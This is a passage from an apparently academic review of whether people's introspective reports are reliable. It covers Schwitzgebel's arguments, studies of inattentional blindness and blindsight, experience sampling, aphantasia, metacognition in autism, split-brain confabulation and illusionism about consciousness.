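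One experiment in Nisbett and Wilson's review does come close to felt experience. In 1969, Philip Zimbardo and colleagues gave volunteers painful electric shocks during a learning task, then asked them to go through it again. They told some volunteers that the research was very important and gave others little reason beyond the experimenter's curiosity. The volunteers given little reason learned faster the second time, and their skin showed a weaker electrical response to the shocks. The researchers proposed that these volunteers had justified their decision to continue by convincing themselves that the shocks weren't very painful. But these volunteers did not report significantly less pain than the others.

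If the explanation is correct, the volunteers had changed their minds about the pain without being able to say so. It is less clear whether the pain itself had changed. The shocks may have hurt less without the volunteers noticing. But Zimbardo recalled that when he pointed out how much faster they had learned, a typical answer was "I guess maybe you turned the shock down", which suggests that some of them did feel a difference. Or the shocks may have hurt just as much, and only the volunteers' sweating and learning speed had changed. Neither directly measures pain, and researchers usually find out how much something hurts by asking.

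## Adults' reports of what they are experiencing now

People sometimes can't say why they preferred one face to another. Schwitzgebel (2007), in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, argues that people are also often badly wrong about their current experience, such as how a face looks to them, even when they consider it calmly. He returned to the argument in a 2011 book, *Perplexities of Consciousness*.

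### Schwitzgebel's case

Few philosophers still think people are infallible about their current experience, but most of the mistakes they allow for are brief, minor or due to illness. Schwitzgebel thinks people also make larger ones. He asks his readers whether joy always feels much the same, whether it is in the head or the chest, and whether it is anything more than a set of bodily feelings. Most people hesitate over these questions, although they have felt joy many times and can say at once how many wheels a car has. He also describes his wife telling him that he seems angry about doing the dishes again. He sincerely looks for the anger and doesn't find it, but he says she is usually right.

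Philosophers of mind also disagree about what they are experiencing. At a summer seminar in 2002, a group of them spent a week discussing whether thinking has a feel of its own, beyond the images, silent words and emotions that go with it. At the end, 17 said that it does and eight disagreed. Either the eight had overlooked something they experienced all week, or the 17 had reported a kind of experience they did not have.

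Schwitzgebel doubts that people differ so much that both groups were right about themselves, because human bodies follow a common plan. Feet, for example, can be bony or fat, but they all have skin on the outside and toes at the end. He says he would think differently if people's physiology or abilities differed in ways that matched their reports.

Another objection is that people cannot be wrong about how things appear to them. Schwitzgebel answers that "appears" has two senses. It can express a cautious opinion, as when someone says that the Democrats appear to be heading for defeat, or it can describe visual experience, as when someone says that one line in an illusion appears longer, though she knows it isn't. If the illusion is weak, she may hesitate over whether it affects her at all, and she may decide wrongly.

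Schwitzgebel grants that it is hard to be wrong about a severe pain or a bright red object straight ahead. He thinks these easy cases don't make introspection more reliable than ordinary perception, because it is also hard to be wrong about the chair one is sitting on. His argument doesn't settle whether introspection works by inference or by a monitoring mechanism, since either could produce the errors if it worked badly.

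### The edges of the visual field

Schwitzgebel's best example is one that readers can check, using a demonstration suggested by the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

1. Draw a playing card without looking at it.
2. Fix your eyes on a point straight ahead, and hold the card at arm's length, just out of view to one side.
3. Keeping your eyes still, move the card slowly towards the centre until you can tell its colour, its suit and whether it is a jack or a queen.

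The eye makes out fine detail only in a region one or two degrees wide, about the size of a thumbnail at arm's length. Most people are surprised by how close to the centre of their vision they have to bring an object to see it in detail. Yet most people Schwitzgebel asks say they see a large part of their desk clearly at any one moment. He suspects they check by looking at the stapler, then the pen, find each one clear, and conclude that everything is clear at once.

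The card exercise shows only that people overestimate what they can make out. Their experience might still be sharp all over, if the brain fills in what the eye misses. Schwitzgebel therefore suggests a second exercise, in which you let your eyes wander over a book cover while attending to the parts you are not looking at. Most people who try this tell him they were wrong, and that the clear region is tiny and keeps moving. Even if they were right before and are wrong now, introspection has still misled them once.

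Vision scientists disagree about whether people are mistaken when they first say that they see colour and detail out to the edges of their vision. Haun (2021), in *What is visible across the visual field?*, ran photographs through a model of human vision and found no large qualitative difference in colourfulness or sharpness between the centre and the edges. In *How much can we differentiate at a brief glance* (2022), people's accuracy about parts of a briefly seen picture fell by only 10% and 7% towards the edge. Rosenholtz (2020), in *Demystifying visual awareness*, argues that many tests of peripheral vision require information that peripheral vision discards, so people can fail them and still see a great deal.

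*How Does Peripheral Vision Feel Rich?* (Beatson, Metzger and Toscani, 2026) distinguishes two explanations of why the edges of the visual field seem detailed. Either people merely believe that they see detail there, or the visual system supplies some, for example by extending what it finds at the centre. If people merely believe it, they should be overconfident about what they see at the edges. *Peripheral overconfidence in a scene categorization task* (2025) reports such overconfidence, but *Underconfidence in peripheral vision* (2021) reports the opposite. There is also evidence that the brightness people see at the edges depends partly on what is at the centre. So someone who says that a wall looks equally bright all over may be describing her experience accurately even if the wall is not equally bright.

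### Dreams in black and white

In 1942, 71% of 277 American college students said that they rarely or never saw colours in their dreams. When Schwitzgebel gave the same questionnaire to 124 students in 2001, only 18% said so (*Do people still report dreaming in black and white?*, 2003). Aristotle, Descartes and Freud had all apparently assumed that dreams are coloured. *Why Did We Think We Dreamed in Black and White?* (Schwitzgebel, 2002) linked the change of opinion to black and white film, since people who compared their dreams to films would have supposed that their dreams lacked colour too.

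*Do We Dream in Color?* (Schwitzgebel, Huang and Zhou, 2005) tested this idea in China, where students of the same age had grown up with very different access to colour television and films. At a leading university, 76% of students had regular access before age eleven, and 52% said they saw colours in their dreams at least occasionally. The figures were 47% and 39% at a less prestigious university, and 19% and 29% at a rural high school.

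Schwitzgebel and colleagues think it unlikely that the students' dreams really differed, because everyone sees a coloured world all day, and because Americans used colour words equally often in describing their dreams in the middle and at the end of the twentieth century. Within each Chinese group, students' own history with colour media made little detectable difference to their reports. The researchers concluded that students had picked up the prevailing opinion about dreams from the people around them.

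If so, these reports are partly inferences from a shared theory, as the process claim would predict. But people describe a dream only after it has ended, so the students may have been filling a gap in memory. Their answers also depended on how the question was worded. At the less prestigious university, 61% of those asked whether they saw colours in their dreams said "rarely" or "never", while 68% of their classmates who had to choose between "color", "black and white" and other options said they dreamed in colour or in both.

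Schwitzgebel and colleagues think dreams may leave colours unspecified, as a novel can when it describes a woman getting into a car without giving the car a colour. Such dreams would be neither in colour nor in black and white, but none of the American students in 2001 chose "neither" when it was an option.

### Seeing without noticing

In studies of inattentional blindness, people who are busy with a task fail to report something in plain view, like the viewers who missed the gorilla among the basketball players. Many researchers have concluded that these people have no experience of it at all. Their usual evidence is that the people answer "no" when asked whether they noticed anything unusual. But a person who half-noticed something may also say no, if she is unsure of it or doesn't want to seem to have neglected her task.

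Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, tested some 25,000 people. In their first experiment, people judged which arm of a briefly shown cross was longer. On the fourth trial, a red line appeared with the cross, near the edge of the display. Of the 374 people analysed, 29% said they had noticed nothing unusual. The researchers then told participants there had been a line and asked which side it was on. Of those who reported noticing nothing unusual, 64% chose the correct side, where guessing would give 50%.

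This result doesn't show that everyone saw something, because it would happen if about 27% of them had some idea where the line was and the rest guessed. But in a much larger experiment, even the 204 people who were highly confident that they had noticed nothing did better than chance. In other experiments, a shape crossed the screen for five seconds while people counted how often some squares bounced off the walls. Those who missed the shape still identified its colour and form slightly better than chance, but not which side it had been on.

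Nartker and colleagues also showed some people no extra object and asked them the same question. This let them separate how well people could detect the object from how willing they were to say so. The standard calculation uses the share of people who say yes when the object is there (*H*) and when it isn't (*F*):

sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

bias: *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *z* turns a share into a position on a bell curve, with 50% at zero. In the last experiment, *H* was 0.71 and *F* was 0.073, so *z*(*H*) was about 0.55 and *z*(*F*) about −1.45. That makes *d′* about 2.0 and *c* 0.45. A *c* of zero would mean no bias, and a positive *c* means that people lean towards saying no. With the same *d′* and no bias, about 84% of those shown the object would have said yes instead of 71%, but there would also have been more false alarms. Much of the apparent blindness in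 that experiment could therefore be caution.

Nartker and colleagues acknowledge that people might have used information they never experienced, but they think a deliberate, correct judgement about something's colour is evidence of having consciously seen it, unless there is good reason to think otherwise. They treat awareness as a matter of degree and tentatively suggest that inattention weakens it without abolishing it.

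### Blindsight

Blindsight was supposed to provide such a reason. The most studied patient, known as GY, lost nearly all of his left primary visual cortex in a traffic accident at the age of eight. He says he has lost all vision to his right, and as a boy he walked into lamp-posts. Yet when researchers make him choose, he can tell which way something on that side is moving, in some conditions almost without error. Most researchers conclude that he sees it unconsciously.

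Phillips, who also worked on the inattentional blindness study, disagrees in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (2021), arguing that these patients have very poor conscious vision and are unusually reluctant to call it seeing. GY can demand strong evidence before saying that anything is there, but when he has to say which of two intervals contained a spot, he can pick the one that produced the stronger impression, even if neither would have made him say yes. *The nature of blindsight* (2022) notes that some patients do better when researchers ask them to report being "aware" of something rather than "seeing" it.

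Michel and Lau's reply, *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?* (2021), accepts that some patients are aware of some things, such as fast movement, but argues that caution can't explain everything. It cites an experiment that gave GY weaker images on his good side to make him equally accurate on both sides. He reported awareness on 43% of trials on the good side and 3% on the bad side. He was just as willing to bet money on his answers on the bad side, so he evidently wasn't cautious about that side in general. But his bets there matched less closely whether his answers were right or wrong.

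Phillips can say that GY applies a stricter standard for saying yes on his bad side because what he experiences there is so unlike normal vision. Michel and Lau consider this ad hoc unless some further difference explains it. They add that GY couldn't judge which way a line was tilted from an experience with no particular content, such as a sense that something happened. They also distinguish the standard a person uses for saying yes from a possible threshold in the visual system, below which a signal produces no experience. A yes-or-no answer can't show which has changed.

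### More than yes or no

Researchers can give participants more answers to choose from. A common scale has four: no experience, a weak experience, an almost clear experience and a clear experience. In *Seeing without Seeing?*, Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008) studied a patient, GR, who showed typical blindsight in two experiments. Their third experiment suggested that she had poor conscious vision instead.

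Kim and Chong (2026), in *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness*, argue that many apparent mismatches between experience and ability come from crude measures. They think awareness is often partial. Someone may be aware of an object's colour but not its shape, or of a face's broad pattern of light and dark but not its details. If people can answer only "seen" or "not seen", either answer misrepresents such an experience. Kim and Chong cite studies in which blindsight and other supposedly unconscious perception seem to disappear when people can give graded answers. They also cite evidence that people notice that their vision is coarser away from the centre, though they miss subtler variations. On this view, people's sense of what they can do with what they see is fairly accurate, and Schwitzgebel's volunteers may have given a bad answer to an unfamiliar question.

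People may use the lower points of a graded scale even when they have seen nothing. Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi (2016), in *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight*, compared different measures in a patient, SL. According to Michel and Lau, she did no better than chance on four of five tasks, yet reported some awareness more than half the time. The scale doesn't show whether a person who chooses a low point had a faint experience or only inferred that something was there.

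Kim and Chong argue that researchers have demonstrated less unconscious perception than they think, but don't deny that it exists. Their argument covers only consciousness that affects what people can do, mostly in vision. It can't show whether people also have experiences that don't affect what they can do, and it leaves Schwitzgebel's questions about joy and thinking unanswered.

### The beeper

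Questions about joy or thinking in general require people to summarise thousands of moments. The psychologist Russell Hurlburt asks about one moment at a time. His volunteers carry a beeper that goes off at random a few times a day. They note what they were experiencing just before each beep, and within a day Hurlburt or a colleague interviews them in detail about each moment. The interviewers try not to suggest answers. They treat the first day largely as practice, because most people begin by reporting what they assume they must have been experiencing.

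In 2008 Hurlburt and Christopher Heavey published results from 30 students. Inner speech, mental images, feelings, attention to a sensation, and thoughts without words or images each appeared in roughly a quarter of the sampled moments. But the students differed widely. Some never reported inner speech, while others reported it most of the time, and the same was true of images.

Volunteers often discover that they were wrong about themselves. Hurlburt describes people who were sure that they constantly think in words, but whose momentary reports contained little or no inner speech. As in the dream studies, people had a general theory of their minds and hadn't checked it. Their momentary reports contradicted that theory, which is awkward for anyone who thinks the theory also produces those reports. A theory-theorist could reply that the volunteers picked up a new theory from the interviewer.

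Hurlburt and Schwitzgebel agree that people generalise poorly about their own experience, but disagree about how much to trust their reports of single moments. For a 2007 book, they jointly interviewed a young woman called Melanie and argued over how much of what she said to believe. Schwitzgebel worried that even careful questions might shape her answers, and that she might be describing what she thought experience had to be like.

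Brain scans can partly check these reports. In 2016 Hurlburt and several colleagues beeped five people in a scanner. When these people reported spontaneous inner speech, activity in a hearing area of the brain tended to be higher than at other times, but it tended to be lower when they talked to themselves on instruction. This is some evidence that the reports track something real, though the sample is small. The difference also suggests that experiments which tell people to talk silently may not be studying ordinary inner speech.

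### People without images or an inner voice

Some people say they can't form mental images, a condition that the neurologist Adam Zeman and colleagues named aphantasia in 2015. They might have the same images as everyone else but describe them more modestly. Joel Pearson's laboratory in Sydney has looked for differences that don't depend on how people describe their images.

A 2022 study measured people's pupils, which shrink in bright light. Most people's pupils also shrink slightly when they imagine a bright shape instead of a dark one. The researchers found no sign of this in 18 people with aphantasia, although their pupils responded normally to real shapes. Their pupils also widened when they tried to imagine four shapes instead of one. Pupils widen when a task takes more effort, so they were apparently trying. In an earlier study, researchers measured how much people's skin sweated as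 they read frightening stories. The stories affected people with aphantasia much less than other people, but frightening photographs affected both groups.

These are the matching bodily differences that Schwitzgebel said would change his mind about human variety. They make it more likely that people who report no images are right, at least about that. But in 2025 a team that included Pearson found that activity in the early visual cortex of people with aphantasia carried information about which pattern they were trying to imagine. People with aphantasia may form images unconsciously, or have faint ones that they overlook, or the activity may not amount to an image.

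The evidence about inner speech is newer and relies on behaviour. In 2024 Johanne Nedergaard and Gary Lupyan compared 93 adults, some who reported very little inner speech and others who reported a lot. Those who reported little were worse at remembering lists of words and at judging whether the names of two pictured objects rhymed. The two groups switched between tasks about equally well. These results would be expected if the first group really talked to themselves less, since silently saying the names is an easy way to check a rhyme. But the researchers chose people by questionnaire, and Hurlburt's volunteers show that such general answers can differ greatly from what people report at particular moments. Someone who is bad at rhymes for another reason might also conclude from that that she has no inner voice.

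### Experience, judgement, memory or words

When a person's report of her experience doesn't match what she can do, she may have had no experience, or she may have misjudged, forgotten or badly described the one she had. Researchers can rule out some of these explanations by varying how and when they ask, as they can with children's reports of their thoughts.

The wording of reports is the easiest part to check, because people can match what they experience instead of describing it. In one experiment, GY tried to find an image on his good side that looked like what he was aware of on his bad side. He couldn't do this for still images, because anything visible on his good side was "no match at all". So his difficulty describing what happens on his bad side isn't only a lack of words. Forced choices and trials on which nothing appears can address reluctance to say yes.

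People who glimpse a crowded display can report only a few of the items in it. But if a signal just after the display vanishes indicates which part to report, they do much better, whichever part it is. *Iconic versus working memory metacognition to evaluate the richness of perception* (2025) explains that this suggests a detailed trace lasts for a few hundred milliseconds. So someone who can't report an item a second later may have seen it and then forgotten it.

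A mistaken judgement about an experience is hard to tell from an unusual experience, but researchers can try two methods. One is to influence the judgement after the experience is over. Researchers could wake people from dreams and, before asking about colour, talk to some of them about films and to others about novels. If the two groups gave different answers, the conversations must have changed what people remembered or concluded about their dreams, because the dreams had already ended. The other method is to look for a bodily sign of the experience, as Pearson's group did with the pupil. But researchers treat a shrinking pupil as a sign of imagery partly because it shrinks more in people who report vivid images, so it is not a fully independent check on those reports.

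## Autism, brain injury and late access to language

If people use the same theory of mind for themselves and others, anyone who has difficulty understanding other people's minds should have matching difficulty with their own. Psychologists have tested this prediction mainly with autistic people, many of whom say they find other people's thoughts and feelings hard to read. Studies of people with brain injuries and people who were late to learn a first language also provide relevant evidence.

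### What autistic people report

In 1985 Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith found that most of the autistic children they tested, whose average age was about 12, failed a false-belief task that most children with Down's syndrome passed. Many psychologists concluded that autistic people lack a working theory of mind. In *Theory of Mind and Self-Consciousness* (1999), Frith and Francesca Happé extended this conclusion to self-knowledge. They accepted that autistic people have thoughts and feelings, but suggested that autistic people may be unable to recognise them as thoughts and feelings.

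Part of their evidence came from a 1994 study in which Russell Hurlburt, Happé and Frith gave Hurlburt's beeper to three autistic adults. Two of them, Robert and Nelson, reported mostly visual images. Robert was wondering why a new key didn't work, and pictured the levers moving inside the lock. Nelson pictured an old woman he had seen struggling to cross a street, and felt sympathy for her. The third, Peter, reported no inner experience at the beeps.

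Nichols and Stich thought these results counted against the theory-theory. Hurlburt and his colleagues had expected all three to have trouble describing their experience, but only Peter did, and even he could discuss what he was experiencing during interviews. But Peter had also done worst on the theory-of-mind tests, as the theory-theory would predict. Nichols and Stich suggested that people who seldom think about mental states may not bother to mention them, just as someone uninterested in birds may leave a rare one out of a description of a forest. Three people are too few to decide between these explanations.

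Autistic adults have also written about their own minds. Temple Grandin, an animal scientist, remembers deciding, before she could speak, that the only way to refuse a hat was to scream and throw it on the car floor. If her memory is accurate, she knew what she wanted and thought at an age when, according to Nichols and Stich, she could not reliably attribute beliefs to others. But she may be describing the tantrum using concepts she learned later.

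Grandin told the neurologist Oliver Sacks that other children had understood one another so quickly that she wondered if they were telepathic. She said she can now infer their social signals but cannot perceive them. McGeer (2009), in *The Skill of Perceiving Persons*, contrasts this with most people's experience of simply seeing that a friend is disappointed. Grandin's account poses a difficulty for Gopnik's comparison of self-knowledge with expert chess, because she has to apply her theory of mind to others slowly and deliberately, yet doesn't describe having to work out that she herself was frightened. Gopnik could reply that Grandin has had far more practice applying the theory to herself.

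Other autistic people find their own feelings hard to identify. In a 2019 meta-analysis, Emma Kinnaird and colleagues found that about half of autistic people had high scores for alexithymia (difficulty identifying and describing one's emotions), compared with about 5% of non-autistic people. The difficulty is common among autistic people but evidently not part of autism itself. Alexithymia is also usually measured by questionnaire, which relies on people being aware of their own difficulty.

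One experiment came closer to testing awareness of how things look. In 1989 Baron-Cohen let autistic children handle a piece of plastic chocolate. They said that it looked like chocolate and really was chocolate, and some kept trying to eat it. He took this as a sign that they were unaware of their own mental states. Nichols and Stich replied that the children were right about how the object looked and wrong about what it was, whereas three-year-olds who say the sponge looks like a sponge are wrong about how it looks. So the result gives no reason to think that autistic children are unaware of appearances.

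### Tests of confidence

Early controlled studies had mixed results. Nichols describes one in which Farrant and colleagues asked children how they had remembered a list of numbers. Autistic children did about as well as the others, though the researchers had expected them to do worse. One autistic child explained that he had put six and eight together as 68.

*Linking Metacognition and Mindreading* (Nicholson, Williams and colleagues, 2020) reports the most direct test of the theory-theory's prediction. Carruthers, whose account the study supports, was a co-author. In the first experiment, 25 autistic and 25 non-autistic children and teenagers, with an average age of about 13, compared two patches on a screen 60 times, choosing, for example, the lighter blue one. In one version, they then answered the question "Are you confident?" In the other, they bet either 30 or 10 points on their choice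 by clicking on one of two shapes. Researchers have used similar bets to test whether monkeys know when they are unsure.

Someone who can easily tell the patches apart has more to base her confidence on. Nicholson and colleagues therefore compared *d′*, her sensitivity to the difference between the patches, with meta-*d′*, the sensitivity that would explain how well her confidence matched her accuracy:

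metacognitive efficiency = meta-*d′* / *d′*

A score of 1 means a participant's confidence reflects all the information behind her choices, and 0 means it reflects none. When participants reported their confidence on the computer, the autistic group averaged 0.51 and the other group 1.45, a moderate difference (*d* = 0.67). When they placed bets, the autistic group averaged 1.04 and the other group 0.60, a difference that was not significant.

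Nicholson and colleagues concluded that people need a theory of mind to judge their confidence but not to bet well. An easy choice feels good, which may make a large bet attractive even to someone who never thinks about her own mind. An infant who asks for help may likewise be responding only to difficulty.

However, the scoring gave participants little reason to admit doubt. If they said they were confident in a choice, they gained 30 points when it was correct and lost 30 when it was wrong. If they said they were not confident, they gained or lost 10. Someone with a 60% chance of being right would gain an average of 6 points by saying they were confident and 2 by saying they were not. A participant who worked this out would say she was confident nearly every time, however unsure she felt.

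In the second experiment, the researchers tried to occupy non-autistic students' theory of mind with an extra task. While comparing patches, some students also listened to short recorded phrases and chose the word that best described the speaker's state of mind, such as "uneasy" or "provoked". This made no significant difference to their bets but lowered their efficiency at judging confidence. To check whether any extra task would have the same effect, the researchers ran a third experiment in which new participants said whether the speaker was male or female. Some heard the original phrases, and others heard the words in reverse order in a neutral voice.

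| Second task while judging confidence | People analysed | Average *d′* | Average meta-*d′* | Average efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 1.31 | 1.76 | 1.52 |
| Speaker's state of mind | 39 | 1.27 | 1.13 | 0.02 |
| Speaker's sex, normal phrases | 30 | 1.23 | 1.14 | 1.02 |
| Speaker's sex, reversed phrases | 31 | 1.16 | 1.43 | 1.73 |

Efficiency was significantly lower when people judged the speaker's state of mind than in any other condition. But the score of 0.02 is misleading. Dividing that group's average meta-*d′* by its average *d′* gives about 0.9, so a few people with extreme scores must have pulled the average efficiency down. Average meta-*d′* was also almost the same whether people judged the speaker's state of mind or the speaker's sex from normal phrases. Nicholson and colleagues added the reversed phrases because they anticipated that people might notice a speaker's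 feelings automatically, but normal phrases may just be more distracting. The researchers also acknowledge that judging emotions may take more attention than judging sex.

Even if the interference is real, it would not show that self-knowledge depends on a theory developed for other people. Simulation theorists, who think self-knowledge comes first, would also expect the two tasks to compete.

### Later results

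Van der Plas, Mason and colleagues (2021), in *Computations of confidence are modulated by mentalizing ability*, found support for the link in a much larger sample. Among 477 people from the general population, those who were better at understanding others also judged their own accuracy better. Their confidence was more closely related to how quickly they had answered, which suggests they used their speed as a clue. This is better evidence for inference than a correlation between two test scores, because it identifies a clue people may infer from. In a second study, 40 autistic participants scored lower than matched non-autistic participants on both abilities.

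Other studies have found no difference, or the opposite difference. Carpenter and Williams (2022), in *A meta-analysis and critical review of metacognitive accuracy in autism*, pooled 17 studies of 412 autistic and 453 non-autistic people. The autistic groups were moderately less accurate overall (*g* = −0.47), but the results varied widely. The difference was −0.59 for children and −0.27 for adults, and the adult figure was not clearly different from zero. The groups did not differ (0.01) in judging how well they had learned something. Autistic adults may have caught up or found another way to do the tasks. Carpenter, Williams and Nicholson (2019), in *Putting Your Money Where Your Mouth is*, found that autistic adults who bet on their own answers were as accurate as non-autistic adults but took longer.

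Ordin, Barbarroja and colleagues (2025), in *Metacognition and Cognitive Flexibility in Autistic and Neurotypically‐Developing Populations*, asked 33 autistic and 33 non-autistic people whether two shapes would match if rotated, and how sure they were. The autistic group made more mistakes but had higher metacognitive efficiency. This result needs replicating, because the gap between people's confidence in right and wrong answers was about the same in both groups. Even so, it is hard to believe that autistic people have a general inability to know their own minds.

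These studies tested how well people can judge whether their answers are right. Participants were not asked what it was like to see the patches or shapes, and someone could judge their own accuracy badly while being fully aware of a shade of blue.

### Whether autism is a fair test

The argument from autism also assumes that autistic people have a general difficulty understanding other minds. Morton Ann Gernsbacher and Remi Yergeau dispute this in *Empirical Failures of the Claim That Autistic People Lack a Theory of Mind* (2019). They point out that several well-known findings have failed to replicate, scores on different theory-of-mind tests are often unrelated, and many of the tests depend heavily on language.

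Damian Milton, an autistic sociologist, proposed in 2012 that autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other, but psychologists have usually treated only the autistic person's mistakes as a deficit. If Milton is right, an autistic person may have a good theory of minds like her own. She could then use the same theory for herself and others, and still understand herself much better than she understands her non-autistic colleagues. So good self-knowledge in autistic people would not refute the theory-theory.

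### People who feel that their actions are not their own

Nichols and Stich thought autism was half of a double dissociation, a pair of conditions in which each of two abilities is damaged without the other. They believed autistic people have a working monitoring mechanism but a damaged theory of mind. Their opposite case was people with schizophrenia who feel that something else controls their actions or removes their thoughts. One patient said that her fingers picked up a pen but that she was a puppet on "cosmic strings".

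In a 1996 study, Christopher Frith and Rhiannon Corcoran found that patients with these symptoms did quite well on questions about other people's minds. Hurlburt had also given his beeper to four people with schizophrenia and concluded that two of them had no access to their inner experience while they had symptoms. Nichols and Stich suggested that the monitoring mechanism had failed.

But these patients often know what is in their minds. One said that a machine had sucked out her thoughts about her mother. She could report the thoughts, but had a strange belief about what had happened to them. The patient with the pen may have had a problem with controlling movement. The brain normally predicts what a movement will feel like, and a failed prediction could make the movement seem foreign. Someone having a psychotic episode may also struggle with a beeper and a notebook for many reasons. With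 the evidence on autism also in doubt, neither half of the double dissociation is well supported.

### Deaf people who met a full language late

Most deaf children have hearing parents, and many have no full language until they meet signers. These children tend to pass false-belief tasks late, but deaf children whose parents sign to them pass at about the usual age, so deafness itself does not cause the delay.

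Deaf children in Nicaragua created a new sign language after special schools brought them together in the late 1970s. The first children had only an early form of the language, with few signs for mental states, and later arrivals learned a richer one. For *Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding* (2009), Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas tested small groups of both, by then adults and adolescents, on their understanding of false beliefs, using a picture task that required little language. The older signers did worse, although they had years more experience of other people. Over the next two years, some of them learned more signs for mental states, and their understanding of false beliefs improved too.

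This is good evidence that conversation helps people learn to reason about beliefs, and some support for the concept claim as it applies to belief. But Pyers and Senghas tested what signers understood about other people. They did not ask signers about their own past beliefs, their pains or how things looked to them, so a signer who failed the picture task may still have known when she was in pain.

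The closest evidence about self-knowledge is much older. In 1890 the psychologist William James quoted Melville Ballard, a deaf teacher who recalled that, before he had learned any written language, he wondered how the world began. If his memory was accurate, he had at least noticed himself wondering. Ludwig Wittgenstein later asked how Ballard could be sure that he had correctly translated his wordless thoughts into words. The same doubt applies to Grandin's memory of the hat.

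### Explaining what the other hemisphere did

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main connection between the brain's two hemispheres. Afterward, a picture shown to the left of where the patient is looking reaches mainly the right hemisphere, but the left hemisphere usually controls speech.

In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux tested a teenager known as P.S. They showed a chicken's claw to his left hemisphere and a snowy scene to his right, then asked him to choose related pictures. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel. When they asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. Gazzaniga and LeDoux noted that he stated this as fact, not as a guess.

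Gazzaniga concluded that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter" that makes up explanations for whatever the person does. This fits Carruthers's account well, but Nichols and Stich can also explain it, since they think people use a theory of mind to explain their actions, and the surgery had cut off the information that P.S. needed. He may also have felt obliged to answer a direct question. Under any of these explanations, P.S. was mistaken about why he chose the shovel, although he correctly reported seeing a claw.

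The right hemisphere could apparently report some of its own attitudes. When the researchers asked P.S.'s right hemisphere about his ideal job, his left hand spelled out "automobile race" with lettered tiles, though he had said aloud that he wanted to be a draughtsman. So the speaking hemisphere may be unaware of an attitude only because the attitude is elsewhere in the brain.

It is also unclear how completely the surgery divides a mind. In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues reported that two patients could indicate whether and where something had appeared anywhere in their visual field, equally well aloud or with either hand. But they could not compare two pictures shown on opposite sides. Patients differ in their surgery, their earlier epilepsy and how long their brains have had to adapt, so the shovel story may not be typical even of people who have had the surgery.

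### Blind patients who say they can see

In a rare condition called Anton's syndrome, damage to the visual areas on both sides of the brain leaves a person blind, but she insists that she can see. This is roughly the reverse of blindsight. She may describe a doctor's tie when he isn't wearing one, or walk into a chair and blame the poor light. Doctors check her sight by asking her to name or count objects and by watching whether her eyes follow a moving pattern, and brain scans show the damage.

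There are at least three explanations. The first is that she has vivid mental images and mistakes them for sight. Georg Goldenberg and colleagues proposed this in 1995 for one patient, and suggested that her images came partly from what she heard and touched. The second is that the damage keeps information about the loss of vision from reaching the rest of her brain, so she goes on assuming she can see, as she always could. The third is that she also has poor memory or judgement, and can't learn from bumping into furniture.

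These explanations have different consequences for introspection. If she has vivid images, she may be right that she is having a visual experience and wrong only about its source. If she merely assumes that she sees, she may be sincerely reporting an experience she doesn't have, which would be a far more serious error than P.S.'s. Her doctors can establish that she is blind, but they can't use an eye test to find out whether she has an image of a tie.

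Even the more serious error would not show that other people's reports of seeing rest on the same assumption. A fuel gauge that sticks at full after an accident gives a false reading, but working gauges still respond to the fuel. To test whether ordinary reports depend on an assumption, researchers would have to change what healthy people assume about their sight without changing what they see, then check whether their reports change.

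## Theories on which phenomenal consciousness is a posit of the mind's own theory

A patient with Anton's syndrome may sincerely report a visual experience that she doesn't have. Illusionists think everyone makes roughly this kind of mistake about phenomenal consciousness. To make this believable, they have to explain why people are so sure they are phenomenally conscious. Several have proposed that this conviction comes from a theory, or something like one, that the mind automatically applies to itself.

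### The meta-problem

The philosopher David Chalmers named the hard problem of consciousness, which is to explain why experience accompanies the physical processes in a brain at all. In *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers (2018) took up the problem of explaining why people think there is a hard problem. A solution to this meta-problem would explain, for example, why a patient who has learned exactly how a drill excites a nerve may still say, "But that doesn't explain why it hurts."

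Her remark is behaviour, so if physical processes can explain all human behaviour, they can explain the remark. Chalmers asks for an explanation that does not mention consciousness. She may say it because pain really does have a quality that no nerve explains, but anyone who gave that answer would then have to explain the quality. He wants the same kind of explanation for related judgements, such as that experience is not physical, that nobody can know what red looks like without having seen it, and that a physical duplicate of a person might feel nothing.

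Berent's suggestion that people are intuitive dualists is one possible answer. Another comes from *The genuine problem of consciousness*, in which Jack, Robbins and Roepstorff argue that people think about minds with one brain system and about mechanisms with another, and that each tends to inhibit the other. The patient would then find it hard to think of her pain as a feeling and as a nerve signal at the same time. This view places the gap in her thinking and doesn't require denying that she is in pain.

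Chalmers assumed that judgements of this kind are widespread, but welcomed tests of that assumption. *No Problem* (2019) extended the study of Jimmy the robot to other cultures and disputed it. Díaz's *Do people think consciousness poses a hard problem?* also disputed it, based on the survey in which most people agreed that brain activity fully explains pain. If only some people find experience hard to explain, a theory of mind that everyone shares cannot be the whole reason they do.

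Chalmers also points out that an intelligent creature needs some way to keep track of its own mental states, but that this alone would not make those states seem mysterious. People keep track of their beliefs too, and someone who notices that she believes Canberra is in Australia does not usually wonder how a brain could produce that belief. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to derive illusionism from the theory-theory of self-knowledge, because the best evidence for the theory-theory is about beliefs. A theory of mind could explain why experience seems mysterious only if it contained something special about experience.

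### Frankish's illusionism

Frankish (2016), in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*, compares phenomenal consciousness to psychokinesis, the supposed power to move objects by thought. Scientists faced with someone who seems to have this power could revise physics, try to explain the feat with known forces, or look for the trick, which is what Frankish recommends.

Frankish accepts that a person looking at a ripe tomato enters a sensory state that carries information about the tomato and affects what she thinks and does. Introspection detects this state, but it misses most of the detail and misrepresents the state as having a simple felt quality. Frankish calls the physical property that triggers this misrepresentation "quasi-phenomenal" redness. Her report that she is having an experience of red can therefore be a reliable sign of something real in her brain, even though it misdescribes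 it. Frankish denies that experiences have any felt qualities, whereas many philosophers accept the weaker view that these qualities exist but that people are wrong to think they are private or indescribable.

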